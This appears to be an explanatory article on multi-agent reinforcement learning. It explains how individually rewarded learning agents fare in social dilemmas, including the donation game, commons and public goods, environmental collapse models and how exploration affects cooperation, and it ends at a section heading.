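# Individual reward and collective outcomes in multi-agent reinforcement learning

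## Learning agents, their rewards and the measures of a group's success

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies programs learning by trial and error in a shared environment. Each program, or agent, acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and changes its behaviour to increase that reward. The reward is also the natural measure of success when there is only one agent, but not when there are several. As Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) point out in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, a group in which every agent maximises its own reward may still reach a poor collective outcome. The same problem can arise among people who share fisheries, grazing land or irrigation systems, and much of the research uses simplified versions of these settings.

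Textbooks classify these settings by how the agents' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game one agent's gain is another's loss, while in a common-payoff game all agents receive the same reward. The cases that follow lie between these two, and the agents' interests only partly overlap.

### Rewards, returns and policies

An agent's reward is the number it receives at each step. Its return is the sum of those rewards over time, usually with a smaller weight on later ones:

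$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, determines how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. A reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 9.0 to the return if γ is 0.99, about 3.5 if γ is 0.9, and nothing if γ is 0. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) also interprets γ as making the agent act as if the interaction had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to a horizon of roughly ten steps. The experimenter usually chooses γ, and therefore how patient the agent is.

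A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. It can be a small table or a large neural network, and it can involve chance, as in "cooperate with probability 0.7".

The standard model of several such agents together is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 under the name "stochastic game". It consists of a set of agents, a set of possible states of the environment, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each agent. Both the next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions at that step. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the joint action, not on earlier history. In many simulations each agent sees only part of the state, such as the few squares around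 it.

### The donation game

The donation game is the smallest interesting example, with one state and two agents. Each agent either cooperates, which gives its partner a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself, or defects, which has no cost and gives no benefit. With b = 3 and c = 1, the rewards are as follows, with the row agent's listed first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
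| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the two agents meet for a single round. If the partner cooperates, an agent earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the partner defects, it earns 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defection earns 1 more in either case because cooperating reduces an agent's own reward by 1. Both agents therefore defect and earn 0, although each would have earned 2 if both had cooperated. An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the single round.

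The game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, describe two pressures in it. Greed is the temptation to exploit a cooperator, for a reward of 3 instead of 2. Fear is the worry of being exploited by a defector, for a reward of −1 instead of 0. Some related games have only one of these pressures. In the Stag Hunt, nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, but fear alone can keep the agents from cooperating.

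### How the agents learn

Two families of learning rule recur in the cases. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate of its return if it takes action a in state s and then picks the best actions it knows. After each step, on which the agent receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

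The term in brackets is the difference between the agent's new estimate (the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the table's previous entry. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference the agent corrects in one update. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it explores by choosing an action at random, because it can't correct the entry for an action it never tries.

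In a single-round donation game there is no next state, so the bracket reduces to r − Q. Suppose an agent plays many separate rounds, starting with both entries at 0 and α = 0.5. It cooperates with a defector, receives −1, and lowers the entry for cooperation to −0.5. It then defects against a cooperator, receives 3, and raises the entry for defection to 1.5. From then on it mostly defects. The order of events hardly matters in the long run. If partners cooperate with a fixed probability p, the entries settle around 3p − 1 for cooperation and 3p for defection, a gap of 1 for every p.

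Actor-critic learning divides the work. The actor is the policy itself, a function π with adjustable parameters θ that gives the probability of each action. The critic is an estimate V(s) of the return to expect from state s. After each step the actor's parameters change by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more likely, and η sets the size of the move. If the step went better than the critic's estimate, the bracket is positive and the action becomes more likely; if it went worse, the action becomes less likely. The algorithm also uses the bracket to correct the critic's estimate.

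Neither formula contains any other agent's reward. In independent learning, each agent applies such a rule to its own experience and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained their agents this way in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, using a neural-network version of Q-learning. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used actor-critic method.

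### Why the environment seems to shift

Treating the others as part of the environment has a price. From agent i's point of view, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after its own action is

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

Here T is the true rule of the environment and a₋ᵢ is the actions of all the other agents. The formula averages over the others' possible actions, weighted by their policies π. The true rule stays fixed throughout training, but the policies change, so the environment that agent i experiences changes too. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), an independent learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem when the other agents' policies are frozen, and this equivalence fails precisely when they are learning.

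The donation game shows a mild form of this. If partners drift from always cooperating to always defecting, the value of defection falls from 3 to 0, although neither the rules nor the agent's own policy has changed. Defection remains the better action, but in rock-paper-scissors, an example Maisonhaute and colleagues use, the best action itself changes. Paper is the best reply to a partner that always plays rock, and it becomes the worst reply once the partner has learned to play scissors. Researchers call this the moving target problem. Q-learning with a table provably finds the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate suitably, but the proof assumes an environment that works the same way throughout, so the guarantee is lost when partners change their behavior.

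A second difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action, and by which agent, caused a later reward. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that collect resources and share a single reward. If one walks away from a resource just as the other picks one up, the shared reward is positive, so the first agent's learning rule reinforces walking away. Giving every agent the group's reward removes the conflict of interest but can make learning harder.

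### When a Markov game is a social dilemma

In the donation game cooperation is a single action. In a Markov game it is a way of behaving over hundreds of steps, and it comes in degrees. Willis and colleagues therefore compare whole policies, some of which count as cooperation and others as defection. They measure social welfare as the sum of all agents' returns, U = R₁ + … + Rₙ, and call the game a social dilemma if three conditions hold for every agent:

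1. Social welfare is higher when the agent cooperates than when it defects.
2. There is at least one combination of the others' policies against which the agent itself earns more by defecting.
3. The agent earns more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects.

The donation game is a social dilemma. Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3, so each act of cooperation adds 2 to the total. An agent always gets 1 more by defecting, but each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect.

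The condition on private gain requires only that defection be tempting in some circumstances. An older definition by Robyn Dawes, which Fatima and colleagues recount, required defection to be better whatever the others do. Much of the later literature dropped that requirement. Under the weaker condition, a group in an experiment can be in a social dilemma even when each member would get more reward by cooperating, given what the others currently do.

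Cooperation requires different behaviour in two kinds of dilemma. In a commons, a shared resource that anyone can use and that use diminishes, it means restraint. An agent that takes an extra fish or apple keeps the whole gain, but everyone suffers from the slower regrowth. A public good benefits everyone, whoever provides it, so cooperation means contributing. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard version, in which each of k agents may contribute an amount c. The game multiplies each contribution by a factor r between 1 and k and divides the result equally among all k agents. With five agents, c = 1 and r = 3, a contributor gets back 0.6 of the 1 it put in, and the other four receive 2.4 between them. Each agent gains 2 overall if all five contribute, and 0 if none does.

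Commons and public goods also differ in who bears the burden of cooperation. In a commons, every agent faces the same temptation to overuse the resource and can show the same restraint. A public good can survive on the work of a few agents while the rest benefit without contributing, so the question of whose turn it is to contribute is much more likely to arise.

### Self against others, and now against later

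In a commons, an agent trades off its own reward against the rewards of others, and reward now against reward later. These two trade-offs are easy to confuse, but a small calculation separates them. Suppose that picking one more apple gives the picker a reward of 1 but leaves the group with three fewer apples ten steps later, a loss shared equally among its n members. With discount factor γ, the picker's own discounted loss is then 3γ¹⁰/n.

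| | Patient (γ = 0.99) | Impatient (γ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent alone** | 2.71 | 0.32 |
| **Six agents** | 0.45 | 0.05 |

An agent that maximises its return leaves the apple only if its loss exceeds 1, and that happens in one cell of the table. The impatient agent on its own picks the apple and harms nobody except itself at a later time. The six patient agents pick it for another reason: five sixths of the damage falls on the others. More patience cures the lone agent. It does not cure the six, whose share of the loss would be 0.5 even with no discounting at all. (The calculation holds the others' behaviour fixed. Where partners or the environment respond to what an agent does, patience can support cooperation too.)

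A lone agent with its own renewable resource thus faces only the trade-off between present and future rewards. Perolat and colleagues ran that case as a check before they put several agents together, and the single agent learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting its supply. They argue that a lone agent that depletes its resource could always do better by harvesting more sustainably, which is true if it gives future rewards enough weight. The single-round donation game is the opposite extreme, because it has no future rounds and leaves only the conflict between self and others.

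### Measuring how the group fares

The return is the obvious measure of a single agent's performance. Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can measure the performance of a group with mixed interests, and they devised four measures for their apple-harvesting experiment that later researchers have adopted. Below, N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps in an episode (one run of the environment from start to reset), and Rᵢ is the undiscounted sum of agent i's rewards in that episode. Researchers average the results over many episodes.

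Efficiency is social welfare per step:

$$U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes. It compares every agent's return with every other's:

$$E = 1 - \frac{1}{2NW}\,\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R_i - R_j|$$

Here W is total welfare, the sum of all the agents' returns, and both i and j run over every agent.

Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect reward. If t̄ᵢ is the mean step number at which agent i receives a positive reward, then

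$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{t}_i$$

In an episode of 1,000 steps, agents that harvest at a steady pace have a sustainability score of about 500, and agents that strip the orchard evenly over the first 200 steps score about 100. The score does not depend on how many apples the agents collect. An agent that finds a single apple at step 900 scores 900, so sustainability is of little use without a measure of efficiency.

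Peace applies to games in which agents can put one another out of play for a while. It is the average number of agents still in play:

$$P = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\text{number of agents in play at step } t)$$

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) uses the same four measures and adds the return of the worst-off agent, minᵢ Rᵢ. Economists and philosophers call the aim of maximizing this return "maximin" and associate it with John Rawls.

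If two agents have returns of 10 and 0, the double sum counts the difference twice, giving 20, and the denominator is 2 × 2 × 10 = 40, so equality is 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. If both returns are 5, the differences are zero and equality is 1. Total welfare is 10 in both cases, so it does not distinguish them. The next table adds two more pairs.

| Returns | Total welfare | Equality | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
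| 10 and 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 20 and 6 | 26 | 0.73 | 6 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 |

Equality is higher for the pair with returns of 1 each than for the pair with 20 and 6, although both agents in the first pair are far worse off. If no return is negative, the lowest possible equality is 0.5 for two agents and 0.1 for ten, so values from groups of different sizes are not directly comparable. If some returns are negative, equality can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Gallego reports a run of a river-cleaning game in which every agent lost reward by cleaning and none ate, with a perfect equality of 1.00 and an efficiency of −2.87.

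Choosing among these measures is a value judgement. Adding up returns treats a unit of reward as worth the same whoever receives it. Leaving out the discount counts late rewards as much as early ones for the group, even where the agents learned to discount them. The choice can also affect how a system is designed. In Gallego's experiments, a language model wrote the program that controlled all the agents in a game, and an AI coding agent redesigned the system the model used to write it. Gallego told the coding agent to maximise either efficiency or the return of the worst-off agent. The coding agent built in an explicit fairness mechanism, usually a rota for the cleaning, in every run that targeted the worst-off agent's return and in none that targeted efficiency. With one of the two language models tested on river cleaning, switching the target from efficiency to the worst-off agent's return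 raised equality from 0.55 to 0.98 and lowered efficiency only from 3.20 to 3.16.

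## A game in which selfish choices degrade the environment

In the apple-picking calculation, six agents overharvested even when they were patient, because each bore only one sixth of the damage it caused. Geng and colleagues analyse a game in which a defector bears enough of the damage for patience to matter, and they calculate how patient the agents must be for cooperation to last.

The game has a productive state A and a degraded state B. In both, two agents play the donation game at the same cost c, but the benefit is b_A in state A and only b_B in state B. From either state, the next round takes place in A if both agents cooperate and in B otherwise. Each agent sees only the current state, so a deterministic policy is a pair of actions, one for each state. For example, (C, D) means "cooperate in A, defect in B". The analysis below assumes that both agents follow the same policy.

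With c = 1, b_A = 3 and b_B = 1.5, mutual cooperation earns each agent 2 per round in state A and 0.5 in state B, while mutual defection earns 0 in either state. Within a single round, defection always earns 1 more than cooperation, as before, so any reason to cooperate has to come from later rounds.

### A test for stability under learning

Geng and colleagues prove a general criterion. Fix a policy for every agent. Then, for one agent in one state, calculate the return from each possible action, assuming that the agent follows its policy from the next step on and that the others follow theirs throughout:

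$$Q_g(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, Q_g(s', g(s'))$$

Here g(s) is the action that the policy prescribes in state s, R is the expected immediate reward, and T is the probability of each next state, given what the other agents do. If the prescribed action has a strictly higher return than every alternative, for every agent in every state, the set of policies is an attractor, meaning that learning returns to it after a small disturbance. If any prescribed action has a strictly lower return than an alternative, learning cannot settle on those policies as the agents' preferred behaviour.

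This test is stricter than the definition of an equilibrium. An action that only ties for best fails, and the test also covers states that the agents would normally never visit. For example, two agents that always cooperate reach state B only when one of them explores, but cooperation must still be the best action there.

The proof avoids the moving target problem. For example, if the best action beats the next best by at least 0.2 everywhere, no agent's preferred action changes as long as every entry in every agent's Q-table is within 0.1 of its correct value. With every partner's behaviour fixed, Q-learning steadily reduces the remaining errors. The proof follows the average update at a small learning rate and leaves out random fluctuations. The same criterion holds for actor-critic learning. The criterion does not cover tables that start far from the correct values.

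### How patient the agents must be

Start with (C, D), and suppose for now that exploration is so rare that it can be ignored. In state A, two agents that follow this policy each earn b_A − c in every round, for a return of (b_A − c)/(1 − γ). An agent that defects once earns b_A immediately. The next round takes place in B, where both agents defect, and their defection keeps them there with a reward of 0 for ever. Cooperating in A is therefore better if

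$$\frac{b_A - c}{1-\gamma} > b_A \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad b_A - c > b_A - \gamma b_A \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma > \frac{c}{b_A}$$

In state B the partner defects, which keeps the environment degraded whatever the agent does. Cooperating there would reduce the agent's reward by c without improving the environment, so defecting is always better. The policy passes the test in both states if γ exceeds c/b_A.

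Now take (C, C). An agent that defects once in A saves c. The next round takes place in B, where both cooperate, so the agent earns b_B − c instead of b_A − c. That cooperation restores A, and from then on everything is as if the defection had never happened. The whole penalty is one round of lower benefit, discounted by one step. Defecting once in B has the same effect: the agent saves c and spends one more round in B than it otherwise would. Both states therefore give the same condition:

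$$\gamma\,(b_A - b_B) > c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma > \frac{c}{b_A - b_B}$$

In the example the thresholds are 1/3 for (C, D) and 2/3 for (C, C). The table gives the returns from which they follow.

| Policy | State | γ = 0.5: cooperate | γ = 0.5: defect | γ = 0.8: cooperate | γ = 0.8: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(C, D)** | A | 4 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| **(C, D)** | B | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
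| **(C, C)** | A | 4 | 4.25 | 10 | 9.8 |
| **(C, C)** | B | 2.5 | 2.75 | 8.5 | 8.3 |

At γ = 0.5, cooperation can last only if a defection ends it permanently, as under (C, D). Always cooperating, (C, C), is unstable because each agent would gain 0.25 by defecting once. At γ = 0.8 both policies are stable, though (C, C) only by a margin of 0.2. Always cooperating requires a higher γ because a defector loses only one good round, whereas under (C, D) it loses all future good rounds.

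The two thresholds correspond to horizons of only 1.5 and 3 rounds, which are enough because the environment responds in the next round. If each round's actions instead determined the state ten rounds later, the condition for (C, C) would become γ¹⁰(b_A − b_B) > c, and the threshold would rise from 0.67 to 0.96. If the damage, b_A − b_B, is no larger than c, no discount factor below 1 makes (C, C) stable.

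### Permanent defection is stable too

Suppose both agents always defect. An agent that cooperates on its own pays 1 and gains nothing, because its partner's defection sends the next round to B regardless. Restoring the environment takes two. Permanent defection therefore passes the stability test at every discount factor when exploration is rare. (The remaining policy, defecting in A and cooperating in B, never passes.)

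At γ = 0.8 the game has three attractors. Each agent earns 2 per round in two of them and 0 in the third. Which one the agents reach depends on their initial estimates and on chance, so patience makes lasting cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Enough patience removes greed but not fear, which makes the game resemble a Stag Hunt. It still meets Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma.

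Exploration disrupts (C, D) more than (C, C). Under (C, D), one accidental defection sends the pair to B, where both defect until they cooperate by accident in the same round. If each agent picks a random action 10% of the time, it cooperates by accident in 5% of rounds, and a joint accident takes 400 rounds on average. A very patient agent then has a reason to abandon the policy and cooperate in B, so that its partner's next accident restores A. With the numbers used here, this makes (C, D) unstable once γ exceeds about 0.96. Under (C, C), the pair returns to A in the next round, and the same exploration rate only raises the threshold for γ from 0.67 to 0.74.

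Geng and colleagues tested this in simulation with b_A = 5, b_B = 2, c = 1 and γ = 0.999. Over 100 runs, agents that began as permanent defectors consistently learned (C, C). However, *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) reports that in a similar game, patience without exploration can sustain cooperation but does not ensure its recovery after a collapse. The next section covers how learners escape from permanent defection.

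### Why larger groups find it harder

The group version replaces the donation game with a public goods game among k agents. Contributions are multiplied by r_A in the productive state and by a smaller r_B in the degraded state, and both multipliers are below k. Each defector adds 1/k to the probability that the environment degrades. The environment recovers only if every member cooperates.

Suppose everyone cooperates in both states. An agent that defects once in A keeps its contribution c but loses the share r_A c/k that would have come back to it, a net gain of c(1 − r_A/k). With probability 1/k the next round takes place in B, where the agent earns c(r_A − r_B) less than it would have in A. Cooperation is therefore better if

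$$\frac{\gamma\,(r_A - r_B)}{k} > 1 - \frac{r_A}{k} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad k < r_A + \gamma\,(r_A - r_B)$$

In state B, a single defection always delays recovery by one round. The defecting agent gains c(1 − r_B/k), which is always less than c, and loses γc(r_A − r_B). If γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1, the loss exceeds the gain for any group size, and only the limit from state A matters. Otherwise, state B also sets a limit.

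With r_A = 3, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.9, the side condition holds (0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62) and the limit on group size is 4.62. In a group of four, a defector gains 0.25c and expects to lose 0.405c. In a group of five, it gains 0.40c and expects to lose 0.324c. So cooperation is stable among four agents but not among five. Cooperation is harder to sustain in a larger group because a contributor gets back a smaller share of its own contribution and each agent has less influence on the state. A higher γ would not make cooperation stable among five agents, because the limit approaches only 4.8 as γ approaches 1.

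Geng and colleagues also simulated 105 agents that learned in overlapping small groups, with r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999. The formula gives a limit of 4.4 for these values. Cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as group size increased.

The limit is much looser for groups that cooperate only in the productive state. A single degradation then deprives each member of all future rewards, so the condition becomes k < r_A + γ(r_A − 1)/(1 − γ). In the example this allows groups of up to 20, or up to 200 if γ is 0.99. But the policy still works badly for the group. Suppose ten such agents each choose a random action 1% of the time. The environment degrades after about 200 rounds on average. It then recovers only if all ten happen to cooperate in the same round, which in practice never happens. An agent with γ = 0.9 gives almost no weight to an event 200 rounds away,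 so the policy can be stable under learning even though social welfare, which is not discounted, ends up close to zero.

### Slow and severe collapse

Geng's degraded state is a poorer version of the same game, and agents that cooperate can leave it in one round. Climate change prompted a harsher model in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020), a public goods game in which defection moves the actors closer to a collapse that harms everyone. According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), the actors represent cities, states or unions of states, and cooperation represents policies such as reducing greenhouse gas emissions.

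In *Dynamic Interactions*, Barfuss (2024) rebuilds the model for two agents, with one step per year. Contributing costs 5 and the multiplier is 1.2. Before a collapse, each agent earns 1 a year if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, it loses 2 and its partner gains 3. The environment has a 2% chance of collapsing each year if neither contributes, which means it lasts 50 years on average, and a 1% chance if only one does. After a collapse, each agent receives m a year, which is usually negative, and recovery takes 10,000 years on average, whatever the agents do.

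Barfuss distinguishes three regimes. In a tragedy, each agent does better by defecting whatever its partner does. In a coordination game, the greed incentive is absent but the fear incentive remains, as in Geng's game at γ = 0.8. In a "comedy of the commons", neither incentive is present, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. The discount factors in the table follow from Barfuss's formulas.

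| Average time to collapse if both defect | Yearly reward after collapse (m) | Coordination if γ exceeds | Comedy if γ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | −2 | 0.985 | never |
| 50 years | −5 | 0.970 | 0.995 |
| 50 years | −8 | 0.955 | 0.979 |
| 5 years | −5 | 0.667 | 0.903 |

Agents need less patience when the collapse is more severe or closer. With a collapse 50 years away and m = −5, comedy requires γ above 0.995, which corresponds to a horizon of about 200 years.

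If the collapse is too mild, no amount of patience is enough, as in the row with m = −2. Consider an agent whose partner always defects. Cooperating halves the yearly risk, which doubles the expected time to collapse from 50 to 100 years. The agent gives up 2 a year for those 100 years, or 200 in total, to avoid 50 years of m, so cooperating is worthwhile only if m is below about −4. Discounting makes cooperation less attractive, because the sacrifice begins at once and the avoided losses come later. With m = −2, even an agent that doesn't discount the future would defect against a defector.

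Permanent defection is always stable in Geng's games under rare exploration, but it disappears in the comedy. The difference arises because, in the collapse model, a lone cooperator can delay the collapse and permanent defectors have rewards to lose from it. In Geng's two-agent game, a lone cooperator can't delay degradation, because one defection is enough to cause it. In Geng's group game, a lone cooperator makes degradation slightly less likely, but permanent defectors gain nothing from the delay because they earn 0 in either state.

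More actors make the problem harder here too. Each one has less influence on the risk, so the collapse must be more severe before it changes anyone's behaviour. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues find that in large groups the critical impact divided by the number of actors approaches a fixed value, so the harm a collapse does to each actor must grow roughly in proportion to the size of the group. The fixed value does not depend on the multiplier of the public good, which researchers usually regard as the source of the dilemma. This is probably because a contributor in a very large group gets back almost nothing of its own contribution, whatever the multiplier.

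A shared environment can also create a dilemma where none existed. In *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements*, Barfuss, Donges and Bethge (2024) find that tipping points in the environment create some incentives that help collective conservation and others that harm it. *Ex*, a course exercise that accompanies Barfuss's chapter, uses a version in which neither agent's action affects the other's immediate reward. Each agent earns 1 for using the environment intensively or, in the exercise's example, 0.5 for conserving it. After a collapse, both earn 0 until the environment recovers, which takes ten rounds on average. Suppose the risk of collapse is 20% per round if both agents use the environment intensively and 10% if only one does. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in the prosperous state can expect the following discounted average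 reward per round.

| | Partner conserves | Partner intensifies |
|---|---|---|
| **Conserve** | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| **Intensify** | 0.61 | 0.41 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, produced entirely by the shared risk. At γ = 0.5 there is no dilemma, because the agents discount the future so heavily that both do better with intensive use, even after accounting for collapses. Once γ passes about 0.81, both do better if both conserve, but each can still gain by exploiting a conserving partner until γ reaches about 0.98. The dilemma exists between those two values.

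### Full observation, few states, identical agents

All these calculations assume that agents know which state they are in. The learning rule depends on this knowledge even for (C, C), where the policy prescribes the same action in both states. If the agents in Geng's two-agent game could not tell A from B, each agent's Q-table would have a single row, and the update after either action would add the same estimate of future reward. That estimate would cancel when the two actions were compared, leaving only the immediate cost c, so Q-learning would favour defection at every discount factor. Cooperation would still bring the higher return if the partner always cooperated and γ exceeded 2/3, but the agent could not trace the later drop in reward to its own defection. This is a failure of credit assignment. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*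 notes that earlier studies of changing environments assumed perfect knowledge of the state, and compares how far individuals learn to cooperate with and without it.

The game also has only two states, whereas a fishery or an orchard can be at any level between full and empty, and an agent that takes a little too much may see no change for a long time. The calculation with a ten-round delay suggests that the thresholds are as low as 1/3 and 2/3 largely because the environment responds quickly. The agents' policies depend only on the current state, which excludes strategies that depend on the partner's last move.

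The assumption of identical agents is easier to relax, because the stability criterion applies to each agent separately. If one agent in the two-agent example has γ = 0.8 and the other 0.5, (C, D) remains stable but (C, C) does not, since the less patient agent would gain by defecting. In the group game, a single impatient member makes cooperation in both states unstable. Huang, Cao and Wang (2020), in *Learning enables adaptation in cooperation for multi-player stochastic games*, make the agents even more alike by having the whole population share one learned policy. Learning increased cooperation in weak dilemmas and reduced it in strong ones, compared with two non-learning decision rules.

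Actors may also disagree about the danger itself. In the collapse model, an actor with a discount factor of 0.98 would cooperate whatever its partner did if it expected m = −8, but would defect whatever its partner did if it expected m = −2. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity to the expected impact may explain why polarised beliefs about climate change threaten global agreements.

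## Sudden switches between cooperation and defection during learning

The two-state game that Geng and colleagues analyse has two cooperative attractors and one defecting attractor when the discount factor is 0.8. A small disturbance can move learners near the edge of one basin of attraction into another. Sometimes a parameter changes until an attractor disappears, and all the agents that had settled there must move. In other cases, a run of chance events moves the agents across a basin boundary while the parameters stay fixed.

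The evidence for both comes from theory and simulations of small two-action games. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) note in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that the basic assumptions of such learning models have not yet been tested directly in experiments with people.

### A prisoner's dilemma with two basins

*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* uses a harsher version of Geng's game. In the prosperous state A, two agents play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, and any defection again leads to the degraded state B. In B, the agents' actions have no effect. Both receive 0, and the environment returns to A with probability q = 0.05 per round, so recovery takes 20 rounds on average. Each agent's policy therefore reduces to x, the probability that it cooperates in A.

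Suppose both agents have the same x. Cooperating costs an agent c, and it preserves the prosperous state only if the partner also cooperates. The advantage of cooperating over defecting is therefore

$$D = -c + \gamma\,x\,(V_A - V_B)$$

where V_A and V_B are the returns an agent can expect from each state under the current policies. With γ = 0.9, the advantage depends on x as follows.

| **Probability of cooperating (x)** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
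|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advantage of cooperating (D)** | −0.97 | −0.66 | 0.10 | 1.92 | 8.23 |

The sign changes at about x = 0.48. Above that value, cooperation pays, so both agents learn to cooperate more, which makes cooperation pay even better. Below it, the same feedback runs the other way. Without exploration, the two attractors are full cooperation and full defection, and 0.48 is the boundary between their basins. A pair that starts at 0.50 and a pair that starts at 0.46 thus end up at opposite extremes. (If the agents start with different probabilities, the boundary is a curve through the square of possible pairs.)

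### Weak, intermediate and strong exploration

The agents in this study use an actor-critic rule with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random a policy is. The parameter η sets the size of the bonus. The bonus weakens whatever preference the agent has, and its effect is greater when the preference is stronger, whereas ε in Q-learning fixes the share of random actions.

The study measures the preference as z = log(x/(1 − x)), which is 0 for an agent that tosses a coin, about 2.2 for one that cooperates 90% of the time and −2.2 for one that cooperates 10% of the time. If the critic learns much faster than the actor, and the steps are small enough for chance to average out, the preference changes according to

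$$\frac{dz}{dt} = D(z) - \eta z$$

The first term moves the preference towards the action with the higher return, at a speed proportional to its advantage. The second pulls the preference back towards zero.

Without the second term, z is the sum of all past advantages. An agent that has defected for a long time then has a very negative z, and cooperation must earn more for a long time before the agent switches to it. With exploration, the effect of old advantages fades over a time of about 1/η, so a strong preference for an action lasts only if that action keeps earning more than the other. Learning settles where the two terms balance, at D = ηz.

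The study shows the dynamics at four values of η, all with b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.05 and γ = 0.9. Solving the balance equation for these values gives the results below. The boundary is again for two agents with the same x.

| η | Where learning settles (x) | Boundary between basins | Average reward per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.13 or almost 1 | 0.47 | 0.03 or 4.0 |
| **1.5** | almost 1 | none | 4.0 |
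| **3** | 0.52 or almost 1 | 0.82 | 0.13 or 3.9 |
| **5.5** | 0.51 | none | 0.13 |

Weak exploration leaves the defecting attractor in place but moves it above zero. As η rises, this attractor and the boundary approach each other, and at η ≈ 0.89 they meet and vanish. Every pair then learns to cooperate, wherever it starts. The cooperative attractor survives because the advantage of cooperating with a full cooperator is almost 24, whereas the advantage of defecting is never more than 1.

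Strong enough exploration destroys cooperation. At η ≈ 1.96, a new attractor appears near x = 0.5, where the agents act almost at random. The cooperative attractor persists until η ≈ 4.66, then vanishes. x then drops from 0.98 to 0.51 and the average reward from 2.1 to 0.13, because two agents that choose each action with equal probability spend about 94% of their time in the degraded state.

Exploration leads defectors to cooperate here only because the agents give future rewards a high weight. It pulls every policy towards x = 0.5, where agents with γ = 0.9 already do better by cooperating. With γ = 0.5 the original boundary is at 0.64, so agents that have drifted to 0.5 still do better by defecting. The less cooperative attractor therefore exists at every η, and more exploration only removes the cooperative one, at η ≈ 0.74.

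The equation also implies hysteresis, meaning that undoing a change does not restore the old behaviour. If two agents defect at η = 0.5, raising η to 1.5, holding it there until they cooperate, and then lowering it back to 0.5 leaves them cooperating. Hysteresis can also work against the group, because once η has exceeded 4.66, it must fall below 1.96 before cooperation returns.

Learning can also be unstable without switching between attractors. The same study examines a two-state version of Matching Pennies, in which one agent wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Without exploration, no policy that gives every action a nonzero probability can be an attractor. At γ = 0.95, learning is chaotic, and starting policies that differ by only 0.001 drift far apart. With η = 0.1, ten pairs of agents with random starting policies all settled on tossing fair coins.

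Exploration can also end cooperation that rests on a mistaken estimate. Geng and colleagues describe a single-round donation game in which two Q-learners start with identical, optimistic Q-tables. While both prefer cooperation, they rarely try defection, so its estimated value rises slowly. Once it exceeds the estimate for cooperation, both switch to defection and their rewards collapse. They then update the estimate for defection in almost every round, so it quickly falls below the estimate for cooperation, and both cooperate again. With benefit b = 2, cost c = 1 and exploration rate ε = 0.01, cooperation is the preferred action about 99% of the time, although defection would earn more in any single round. The pattern depends on both agents switching together, and it disappears once ε exceeds 1 − √(c/b), or 0.29 here.

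### Escape by chance

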